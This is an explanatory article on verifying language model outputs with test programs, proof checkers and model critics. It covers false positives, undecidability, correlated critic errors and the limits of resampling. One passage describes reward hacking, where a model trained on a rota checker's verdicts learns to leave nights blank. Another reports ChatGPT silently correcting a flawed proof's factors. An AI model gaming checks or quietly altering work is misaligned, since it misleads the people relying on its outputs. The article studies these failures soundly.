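# Model-based critics and executable verifiers for checking language model outputs

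## Two ways of checking a model's output

A large language model learns from a large amount of text and then writes text on request, such as an answer to a question, a piece of software, a timetable or a mathematical proof. Its output is usually fluent and often right, but the fluency can hide errors, so people who build on these models tend to check the output before anyone relies on it. Human experts can do this, but a model produces far more than they have time to read. Two automatic checks have become common. One is an ordinary program that tests the output against fixed rules, and the other is a language model instructed to read the output and judge it.

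The generator is the language model that produced the output. An executable verifier is a program that runs on the output and accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. Test suites and formal proof checkers are examples. A critic is a language model that judges an output, with or without a written explanation. If the critic is also the generator and has no outside signal, the process is called self-critique.

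Published work does not always follow these definitions. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) uses "critic" for both programs and language models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares "verifiers" that are all language models, so they are critics by the definition above.

### A rota and its covering note

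Suppose a ward manager asks a language model for next week's night rota for four nurses, with a short note to send round with it. The manager wants three things. Nobody should work two nights in a row, the unpopular shifts should be shared fairly, and the note should be considerate. The model returns this table:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dev | Chloe | Chloe | Ben | Ana | Ben |

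According to the note, Dev has only one night because he has his children this week, and Ben can easily take Friday and Sunday because he has no family commitments.

To check any of this by program, somebody must first write a specification, the exact statement of what a correct output must satisfy. For the first requirement that is easy. If `nights` is the list of names in the table, the whole check is four lines of code:

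```
for tonight, tomorrow in zip(nights, nights[1:]):
    if tonight == tomorrow:
        return "reject"
return "accept"
```

Fair sharing is harder to check because the programmer has to decide what counts as fair. One programmer might require that no nurse works more than one night more than any other. The table passes this check because Ana, Ben and Chloe have two nights each and Dev has one. Another programmer might think that weekend nights are the ones people mind, and apply the same limit only to Friday, Saturday and Sunday nights. The table then fails, because Ben has two of those nights and Chloe and Dev have none. Both programs correctly implement a reasonable definition of fairness. The optimisation model in *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025) can represent "very different implementations of fairness", but a hospital still has to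 choose one.

Staff may disagree about which norm of fairness to use, and one person may use different norms in different cases. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three. Equality gives everyone the same. Equity rewards contribution, so a nurse who has worked many unpopular shifts, such as Christmas Eve, can expect more flexibility. Need gives more flexibility to people with more constraints, such as single parents. The three nurses interviewed all favoured equality in the abstract but argued from need when faced with particular conflicts. One thought a doctor's appointment should outweigh a trip to the hairdresser. Three interviews in one retirement home are a small sample, but a follow-up study with more participants supported the same pattern. A program that checks a schedule by counting nights would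 apply the principle these nurses stated, but it could miss the needs they cared about in actual disputes.

A manager who wants to balance fairness against other wishes has further choices to make. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) present *ASTOR*, a system that uses a language model to turn plain-language problems into solver code. They distinguish hard constraints, which must hold, from soft constraints, which are preferences that a solution may violate, and describe two ways to combine the soft ones. The first ranks preferences in tiers, so that no gain in a lower tier can make up for a loss in a higher one. The second gives each preference *i* a weight *wᵢ* and a measure of violation *vᵢ*, and minimises the sum of *wᵢvᵢ* plus any base cost. In the published nurse-rostering data they use, violating a "slightly prefers" has weight 1 and violating a "strongly prefers" has weight 3, so whoever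 chose these weights decided that overriding three nurses' slight preferences counts the same as overriding one nurse's strong preference.

A soft constraint in this sense can still go into a program once somebody has made the choices. A program can't check whether the note is considerate, because no one has a rule that separates considerate notes from inconsiderate ones, though it can confirm that the note mentions all four nurses or stays under a hundred words. Kambhampati and colleagues use "soft" for this second kind of requirement, which includes style. They let language models judge such requirements but reserve correctness for programs.

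The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan has built a real version of the rota program. Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues (2025), in *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital*, describe an encoding of about 100 rules, in which equal distribution of workload is a soft constraint. They began with a standard formulation and asked head nurses what was missing. Then, every four weeks for about a year, they generated schedules for the obstetrics and gynaecology wards, asked the head nurse to point out anything unacceptable or unnatural, and revised the rules. Some of her requirements emerged only when she saw a schedule that violated them. They still call the formulation "inherently incomplete", and the software lets head nurses alter the schedules by hand.

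### Sound, complete and partial

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that violates its specification. The four-line program is sound for the rule that no name may appear on two adjacent nights of the table. Soundness doesn't require a verifier to accept valid outputs, so a program that rejected every rota would also be sound.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines soundness and completeness formally, using a ground truth *G*, an ideal judge that always gives the right answer. A check *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is right, and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything that is right. In an experiment, ground truth is only the answer that researchers trust and score the check against, often an answer key or the majority view of human annotators.

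"Complete" has a stronger meaning in "complete verifier" than in the formula. A complete verifier is a program that decides, for every output, whether the output meets everything its users intended. A partial verifier covers only some of the requirements or only some of the cases. The four-line program is partial in both ways, since it ignores the note and reads only one week. If Ana also worked last Sunday, she is about to work two nights in a row, and the program cannot detect it. The Yamanashi system takes past shifts as an input for this reason.

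A check produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. "Positive" here means that the check accepted the output, not that it found an error. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of checking methods, gives an example of a false negative: a rule that expects "2 hours" can reject "120 minutes".

Whether something counts as a false positive depends on the standard. The rota program has no false positives when measured against its own four lines, but it has one by the manager's standard every time it passes a tidy table with a hurtful note. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make a related distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, for critics that score outputs against written criteria. A critic can misapply a good criterion or correctly apply a bad one, and a better critic fixes only the first problem.

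### What each check returns

The four-line program returns "reject" for the table above. With one more line, it could also print "Chloe, Wednesday and Thursday" as the reason. The fairness program returns "accept" or "reject" depending on which definition of fairness its programmer chose. Neither program returns anything about the note. Both will return the same results if the manager runs them again tomorrow.

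A critic reads the table, the note and the manager's request together. A good one might point out that Ben has two of the three weekend nights, and that the note justifies this by saying he has no family, which treats his free time as worth less than other people's. It might add that the note tells the whole ward about Dev's children, which Dev may have wanted to keep between himself and the manager. Real staff make these complaints. One nurse whom Uhde and colleagues interviewed resented coworkers who told her she was young and had no other obligations, and another did not want to tell everybody why she needed to swap a shift.

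The same critic might list Chloe's two nights correctly, miss them, or report a fault that isn't there, for instance by treating Ben's Friday and Sunday as consecutive. A second run might give a different list. If the critic is the model that wrote the note, whatever led it to write the sentence about Ben may also lead it to accept that sentence.

### Three uses of a check

The simplest use is filtering. The manager's software can generate new rotas until one passes the check, or generate many and keep the best. Both procedures are called resampling. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, the generator produced up to ten solutions, stopping when the critic accepted one. If the critic rejected all ten, the last one was used. Filtering needs only a verdict or a score, and it gives the generator no information about what was wrong with the failed outputs.

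A check can also give feedback for a revision. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a loop in which the generator proposes a plan, a bank of checks tests it, and the feedback goes back to the generator as the next prompt. The feedback can simply say "no, try again", name one fault, or list every fault. If it only says "no, try again", the model may change any part of the rota. If it names Chloe's two nights, the obvious repair is to give Thursday to Dev. The new rota passes the adjacent-nights and equal-count rules, but Dev had been limited to one night because of his children. Critics have an advantage here because they can give advice on matters for which a program has no rule. In *CriticGen* (2026), a single model scores its answer, diagnoses the weaknesses, writes a suggestion and then rewrites the answer, all under one rubric (a list of written criteria that a critic scores one by one).

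The third use is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces several responses to each problem, an automatic check gives each response a 1 or a 0, and the training procedure makes the rewarded responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi point out that the standard procedure amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives. For example, the rota program doesn't check that every night has a nurse, so a table with Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday left blank passes all four lines. A filter would occasionally let such a table through, but a model trained on the program's verdicts could learn to leave nights blank routinely. This would be reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward while the quality its designers intended stalls or falls.

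### Why the choice matters

A program takes almost no compute to run and gives the same result every time, but it checks only the requirements somebody wrote into it, and writing them can take a year, as it did in the Yamanashi project. Language models can now do some of that writing. On 355 problems with soft constraints, Goel and colleagues' system produced a formulation with the right solution 88.5% of the time, so the program itself would be wrong on roughly one problem in nine.

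A critic needs only a request in plain words as its specification, and it can comment on anything in the output. But it makes mistakes, and they may be the same ones the generator made. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that a critic helped most when it came from a different model family, and least when a model judged its own work. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family. Shared blind spots are one explanation. Another, which Lu and colleagues raise, is that newer models already check their work while solving, so a second pass has less to find. Qwen3 showed signs of such checking in 96% of its outputs. All the models tested were open, with at most 72 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems of late 2026.

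*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. Each model judged a fixed set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, some its own and some from other models, without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how easy each error was to miss.

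Using other models as judges only partly solves the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence bears on another, and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the 51 may be debatable, but that would hardly account for a gap of this size.

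Kambhampati (2024) noted in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that it is hardest to tell whether a critic helped on tasks for which nobody can write a sound verifier, such as improving an essay, so these are also the tasks where it is easiest to mistake a poor critic for a good one. His low opinion of the models' abilities rests on systems from 2023 and earlier, but the measurement problem does not depend on how able the models are.

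Several questions therefore need evidence. Which tasks can a program check completely, and which only in part? Does self-critique add anything when a sound program exists? When none exists, does self-critique improve the output or only change it? How often do critics and programs accept bad outputs or reject good ones in practice? What happens to those errors once a generator trains against them? And for a task like the rota, where one requirement involves counting and another involves tact, which check should decide each part?

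## When no program can fully check an output

For some tasks, a program can fully check an output. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a model might answer (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The program checks that the expression contains those four numbers and no others, and that it equals 24. In graph colouring, the model must give each point in a network one of a fixed number of colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The program counts the colours and checks that the two points joined by each line have different colours.

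A plan validator checks a plan by simulating it. In Blocks World, a standard test for planning software, a robot arm moves one block at a time and may lift a block only if nothing sits on top of it. The validator keeps a record of where every block is. Before each action, it checks the conditions that action requires. It rejects the plan if any condition fails and otherwise updates the record. After the last action, it compares the record with the goal. Suppose block C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. The plan "move A onto B" fails because C is on top of A, while "move C to the table, then move A onto B" passes. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, similarly checks a formal proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of its logic.

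In all these tasks, the rules are exact and undisputed, the problem and the output contain everything needed to apply them, and applying them takes little computation. Checking can be far easier than solving. Finding a valid colouring of a large network may take a very long search, but checking one takes a single pass over the network's lines. Kambhampati accepts this for many computational tasks but doubts that it helps a language model check its own work, because he thinks the model's solutions and its checks are both guesses.

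Six conditions can rule out a complete verifier. Designers can restrict the output to a form that a program can judge, require a certificate (extra material that a program can check) with the answer, or check only part of the requirement. How well each approach works depends on the condition.

### Nobody can write the rule down

The nurses' rota had two forms of this problem. People have tacit knowledge of what makes a note considerate, which they can use without being able to state it, and they disagree about what is fair. More computing power would not help with either. When no specification is adequate, Barr and colleagues treat the human tester as the last resort, because people may know informal expectations and norms that nobody has written down.

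If the manager restricted the model to five approved sentences, a program could check the note completely, but there would be little reason to have a model write it. A certificate doesn't help, because a program would need the missing rule for considerateness to check a proof that the note is considerate. A partial check is more useful. A program that rejected every note containing "children" or "family" would have stopped both of the remarks that staff might resent. But it would also reject a harmless invitation to a family day and pass any hurtful note that used neither word.

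### No program can decide every case

When the output is itself a program, a full check can be mathematically impossible. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so "has fewer than a hundred lines" is not semantic. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, as with "sorts every list correctly". Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

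The proof starts from Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts otherwise. When D is given its own text, H's prediction is wrong, so H cannot exist.

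Now suppose a verifier V could decide whether any program sorts every list correctly. Let Q be a program that does. To find out whether some program M halts on input x, write a third program:

```
def T(y):
    M(x)
    return Q(y)
```

If M halts on x, T then does exactly what Q does, so it sorts. If M runs forever, T never returns anything, so it doesn't sort. V's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether M halts on x, which no program can determine in every case. The argument works for any property that an endless loop lacks. If an endless loop has the property, as with "never returns a negative number", Q should be a program that lacks it, so that T has the property exactly when M runs forever.

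A verifier can still decide many programs if it may answer "unknown" on the rest, because the theorem only rules out deciding all of them. The 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, has 2,328 tasks that ask whether a C program terminates. A tool loses 32 points for wrongly reporting that a program terminates and nothing for answering "unknown", so abstaining is safer when a tool can't find a proof. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to language models, sampling ten answers per task and counting any disagreement as "unknown". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third, behind one specialised tool.

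A model's verdict alone comes with no guarantee, so the competition also requires a certificate for non-termination. The certificate is a graph of program states containing a loop that the program can follow forever, and a validator can usually confirm it in under a second. GPT-5 supplied a valid graph for only 41% of the programs it correctly identified as non-terminating. Requiring the certificate would make these verdicts trustworthy, but it would also reject more than half of the correct ones.

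Restricting the programming language makes some properties decidable but not others. If programs may use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, and may not call themselves, every program terminates. Whether a program gives the right answers can still be undecidable. Consider a function that runs a program M on an input x for *n* steps and returns 1 if M has finished and 0 if it has not. The function obeys the restrictions, but anyone who could decide whether such a function returns 0 for every *n* could solve the halting problem.

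### Tests cover finitely many inputs

Most people check a program by running it. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open language model for code, points out that no finite run can show that a program loops forever, and that nobody can list enough runs to show that it halts on every input. Testing has the same weakness even when the question is decidable. Suppose a model writes a function that calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by 4. The function would pass a test on every year from 1901 to 2099 but gets 2100 wrong. Anyone who knows the calendar rule can find the fault by reading the code.

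Even for the inputs a tester tries, somebody has to know the right output. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. According to Barr and colleagues, most testers in industry have neither a formal specification nor an automated partial oracle and must inspect results by hand. Sometimes inspection is impossible too, and lecture slides from COINSE, a software-engineering research group, give the example of a program written to answer a question that nobody has answered, as in much of scientific computing.

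Partial checks can still catch errors. Computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine is never above 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. Testers can also check known relations between outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. The cosine of *x* must equal the cosine of −*x*, whatever the value is. But a program that returned 0.5 for every input would pass both checks.

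Tests can cover every input when the range of inputs is restricted. If the leap-year function accepts only the years 1901 to 2099, 199 tests check it completely. A proof of correctness is a certificate that covers unlimited inputs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a third option, checking the program's results each time it runs. For a sorting program, this means confirming that each list comes out in order and with the same elements. That check is complete for that list, but the user learns of a fault only when it occurs.

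A checking program can be wrong because it was written and tested on too few cases. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to judge whether an agent had completed a task in a web service. They then changed the starting data but kept the instruction and the checking program the same. Of 172 programs that had judged every test outcome correctly with the original data, nine made errors after the change. One task required the agent to leave a garden plot's status unchanged. The status was "Active" when a model wrote the program, and the model put that word into the code. When the plot started as "Dormant", the program rejected agents that had left it alone and accepted a change to "Active". A second program that the same model wrote for this task read the starting status from the data and did not make this mistake.

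### The deciding information comes too late

Suppose a user asks for a program that extracts part of a name. The user's two examples turn "Ana Ruiz" into "Ruiz" and "Dev Shah" into "Shah". A program that returns the last word fits both examples, and so does one that returns the second word. Given "Mary Ann Lee", however, the first program returns "Lee" and the other returns "Ann". If the user hasn't said what should happen to such a name, running both programs shows that they disagree but not which is right.

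Strozzi (2026) studied this situation in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, using a small language for transforming text. An interpreter could run any program in the language exactly, with almost no compute. For each task, a generator saw two examples and proposed eight programs, and the interpreter discarded those that failed either example. The system then chose one of the remaining programs, and further examples, hidden until after the choice, determined whether it was right. The interpreter could not fully check the programs before the choice because it did not have the hidden examples.

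Strozzi trained a critic to choose among the programs that passed both visible examples. On tasks where those programs gave different outputs on the hidden inputs, the critic picked a correct one 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a baseline that chose without it. This raised the success rate over all tasks by 9.1 percentage points, with the whole gain coming from the tasks where outputs differed. In the two runs with full counts, each of these tasks had at least one correct program for the critic to choose. On about one task in eight, some programs passed both visible examples but none of the eight candidates was correct, so no ranking could help. The generator and the critic were also variants of the same small model, tested on one artificial language, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary programming.

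Extra information reduces the problem. With five visible examples instead of two, the surviving programs disagreed on 10.5% of tasks instead of 26.5%. Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that gets more information by finding inputs on which candidate programs differ and asking the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of generated code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. This works when the user knows the answer. If the output is a forecast of next month's sales, nobody can supply the missing information today, and a certificate can't contain it either.

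### The check costs too much

A program that could fully check an output may take too long to run. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 10²² years. An 8-bit version has only 65,536 pairs and can be tested almost instantly, but those tests would miss a fault that appears only with larger numbers. A certificate is the best option here because one proof can cover all the pairs. It moves most of the work from the checker to whoever produces the answer. The SV-COMP tools, for example, have up to 15 minutes of processor time to reach a verdict that a validator can then confirm in less than a second.

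Somebody also has to build the check. A year of work, as in Yamanashi, is reasonable for a program that runs every month but not for a rota that a ward will use once. In mathematics, the effort required has changed quickly. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) says that until very recently, writing a proof that a machine could verify was "excruciatingly tedious". On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, along with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, meaning that the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a company blog post, repeats OpenAI's figures: 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise it, with about 10,000 agents running at once. That is fast, but few people could pay to run so many agents.

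### The formal statement differs from what people meant

A proof checker needs a formal statement, and somebody has to write one from ordinary language. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that occurs twice. A program proved correct for one reading is wrong for a user who meant the other. Written mathematics can also be ambiguous. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists several formal objects that the same written integral could denote.

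A formal statement can also be too weak. Lahiri discusses a machine-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because nothing in it requires the program to return the shared elements. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of machine-written specifications in Lean, found a related fault in statements of the form "A or B" where B is trivially true, so even a useless program satisfies them. Some faulty specifications had passed an automatic test of equivalence, and their defects were found only when Claude attempted proofs with them.

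Even an exact and faithful statement of a problem may not capture the question people cared about, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. The official prize problem allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof settles the official problem, but that most experts had in mind a fluid with no such force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot extend to that case.

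Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that no algorithm can always translate mathematical text into Lean faithfully. Their construction starts with a numbered list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in a fixed number of variables. Polynomial number *e* is written *p*ₑ(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ), with *k* at least 9. A textbook defines *n*ₑ as the least natural number *n* for which *p*ₑ = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. It then sets *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and remarks that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark presupposes that *n*ₑ exists. If *p*ₑ = 0 has a solution for every *n*, then *n*ₑ does not exist and *r*ₑ is undefined.

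Deciding whether *n*ₑ exists is harder than the halting problem. For every program, there is a polynomial in the list that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program halts on input *n*. So *n*ₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. A device that could decide whether any program halts on any input could test the inputs one at a time, and would eventually find one that makes the program run forever, if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and Bastounis and colleagues use a known result of logic to show that no other method using the device can always decide the question either. A second theorem uses definitions with longer alternations of "there is" and "for every". Each added alternation makes the question one level harder, with no upper limit.

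The theorem applies only to a translator that must answer for every text, with either a faithful translation or a statement that none exists, and must never be wrong. It doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", just as Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the termination tools. A translator could also add "if *n*ₑ exists" to the Lean statement, which would make the assumption explicit without settling whether it is true, though arguably the statement would then no longer match the textbook's. Because the polynomials were chosen to be difficult, the theorem can't be used to estimate how often ordinary papers are mistranslated.

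The paper also shows how Lean can accept a mistranslation. Lean has a function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, and by convention it returns 0 if the set is empty. The polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* has the solution (*n*, 0) for every *n*, so the number *n*ₑ doesn't exist. But code that uses this function sets *n*ₑ to 0, which makes *r*ₑ equal to 1, and the code compiles. Lean has then checked a true statement about the number 1 that isn't in the textbook.

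A written proof can differ from its Lean version even when both reach the same theorem. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write the proof in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and produced a valid proof. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem without revealing the error in the original argument.

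Bastounis and colleagues found differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Later, the paper bounds a term involving pressure by an expression in one quantity, while the Lean code uses a different method and reaches a different bound that also involves a second quantity. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is true, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they object to treating the Lean code as a check of the written argument. A mathematician might want to reuse Lemma 8.6 with *m* + 4 derivatives, and the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues cite do not establish that version.

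As they point out, translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to check that translation. Restricting what people must compare is more practical. If the only question is whether the theorem is true, experts need to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, and Lean can check the proof. Partial checks help with specifications. Lahiri recommends altering known correct outputs and seeing whether the specification rejects the altered versions. This would expose the specification that accepts an empty list.

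### A missing program does not make a critic reliable

Some of these conditions limit critics as much as they limit programs. A language model is a program, so by Rice's theorem no critic can be right about every piece of code. A critic also can't know next month's sales. Strozzi's critic could do better than chance because the programs people want are not a random selection from those that fit two examples, and training could teach it which kinds were likely. That training depended on the exact verifier, which labelled the critic's training examples and later scored its choices. No such verifier exists for whether a note is considerate.

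Models have a mixed record at judging translations into Lean. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had formalised 26 mathematics textbooks. According to Bastounis and colleagues, it had relied mainly on other models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who went through them said none was accurate. But GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in the Lean version of Lemma 8.6 in less than four minutes. Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma they suspected, and they could check its answer by hand because it identified the relevant lines of code.

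## What follows from a check that is sometimes wrong

A check that makes mistakes can still be useful. How useful depends on how often the generator succeeds, as well as on the check. Suppose a generator gets a certain kind of task right with probability *p*. The check accepts a share *T* of the correct outputs and a share *F* of the wrong ones. Of all outputs, a share *pT* is then correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*F* is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

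*A* = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

In an invented example, a critic that checks generated code has *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.2, and a test suite has *T* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.02. On a task with *p* = 0.5, 82% of the programs that the critic accepts are correct, compared with 98% for the test suite. On a harder task with *p* = 0.05, the figures fall to 19% for the critic and 68% for the test suite.

Out of 1,000 programs for the harder task, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The critic accepts 45 of the correct programs and 190 of the wrong ones, while the test suite accepts 40 of the correct programs and 19 of the wrong ones. When nearly all of the generator's programs are wrong, even a small *F* can let through more wrong programs than there are correct ones.

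In terms of odds, the formula becomes *A*/(1 − *A*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *T*/*F*. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *T*/*F*, which is 4.5 for the critic and 40 for the tests. Since *T* can't exceed 1, a large improvement requires a lower *F*. If the critic accepted every correct program, *A* would rise only from 19% to 21%, but halving *F* instead would raise it to 32%. Reaching 90% would require an *F* of about 0.005.

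### Combining two checks

A developer could accept only programs that pass both checks. If the two err independently, a correct program passes both with probability *T* = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a wrong one with probability *F* = 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. Accepting programs that pass at least one check instead gives *T* = 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 and *F* = 1 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.216.

| Check (invented figures) | *T* | *F* | Correct share at *p* = 0.5 | Correct share at *p* = 0.05 |
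|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 19% |
| Test suite | 0.8 | 0.02 | 98% | 68% |
| Both must accept | 0.72 | 0.004 | 99% | 90% |
| Either may accept | 0.98 | 0.216 | 82% | 19% |

Requiring a program to pass both checks helps most on the harder task, though it rejects 28% of the correct programs. Accepting a program that passes either check is hardly better than using the critic alone, because it still accepts every wrong program that the critic approves.

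The figure of 0.004 holds only if the critic's errors are independent of the tests' errors. *F* depends on how often the critic accepts wrong programs that have already passed the tests. If the critic and the tests both overlook the same case, such as an empty list, the critic might accept 80% of those programs instead of 20%. *F* is then 0.016, and the correct share on the harder task drops from 90% to 70%. If the critic accepts all of them, the correct share is 65%, which is worse than the 68% from the tests alone, because the critic rejects none of the wrong programs that the tests missed and still rejects a tenth of the correct ones.

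If a model checks its own answer by solving the problem again and comparing the two answers, *F* is the chance that it repeats its mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, small open models answered medical-image questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, and 79.0% of the time the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it.

Different models can share a mistake too, as Kohli's nine judges did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement looks the same whether both models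 are right or both are wrong.

Asking more critics can even make a check worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared one verdict from a pool of eight critics with a majority vote over nine verdicts. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, the vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by only 2.6%, so *T*/*F* fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight critics, and a majority vote makes the more common verdict more likely. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, most critics did not share the mistakes, and the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

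### Why resampling reaches a ceiling

Suppose a generator resamples, making up to *N* attempts and returning the first one that passes. If *s* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* is the chance that a single attempt passes, the chance of returning a correct output is

*A* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

As *N* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, but *A* does not change. With the invented test suite and the harder task, the chance of a correct result is 31% with ten attempts and 68% with 100. Further attempts add almost nothing. A run of 100 attempts has a 99% chance of including at least one correct program, but in about a third of runs a wrong program passes first. False negatives do much less harm here, because they only make the search longer.

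Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, at a time when researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones given enough attempts. A weak model can't match a strong one this way if the strong model's success rate on a single attempt is higher than the weak model's *A*. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the check and much larger test sets as the ground truth. One wrong solution, for a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

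Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. All these models are now old, so the comparison with GPT-4o is out of date, but the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve follows from the formula and applies to any generator with an imperfect check.

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result on HumanEval, where *F* rose with ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 1 − *A*. A strong model's mistakes may be subtle enough to pass more often, but it makes fewer of them. For example, with *T* = 1, a weak model with *p* = 0.1 and *F* = 0.02 has an *A* of 85%, and a strong one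 with *p* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 has an *A* of 97%. Anyone who measures *F* on one generator and then switches to a better one should therefore measure it again.

The formula also treats every task as equally hard, but a failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They classed 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accepted all correct solutions and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that a solution accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard.

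With only one attempt, the main danger is false negatives. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. When Iyengar used a critic to decide whether to submit a single attempt, the share of faults fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic discarded correct fixes and there was no other attempt to submit. False positives matter little at this stage, because they lower the chance of success by at most *N* × *F* compared with a check that has the same *T* and never accepts a wrong output.

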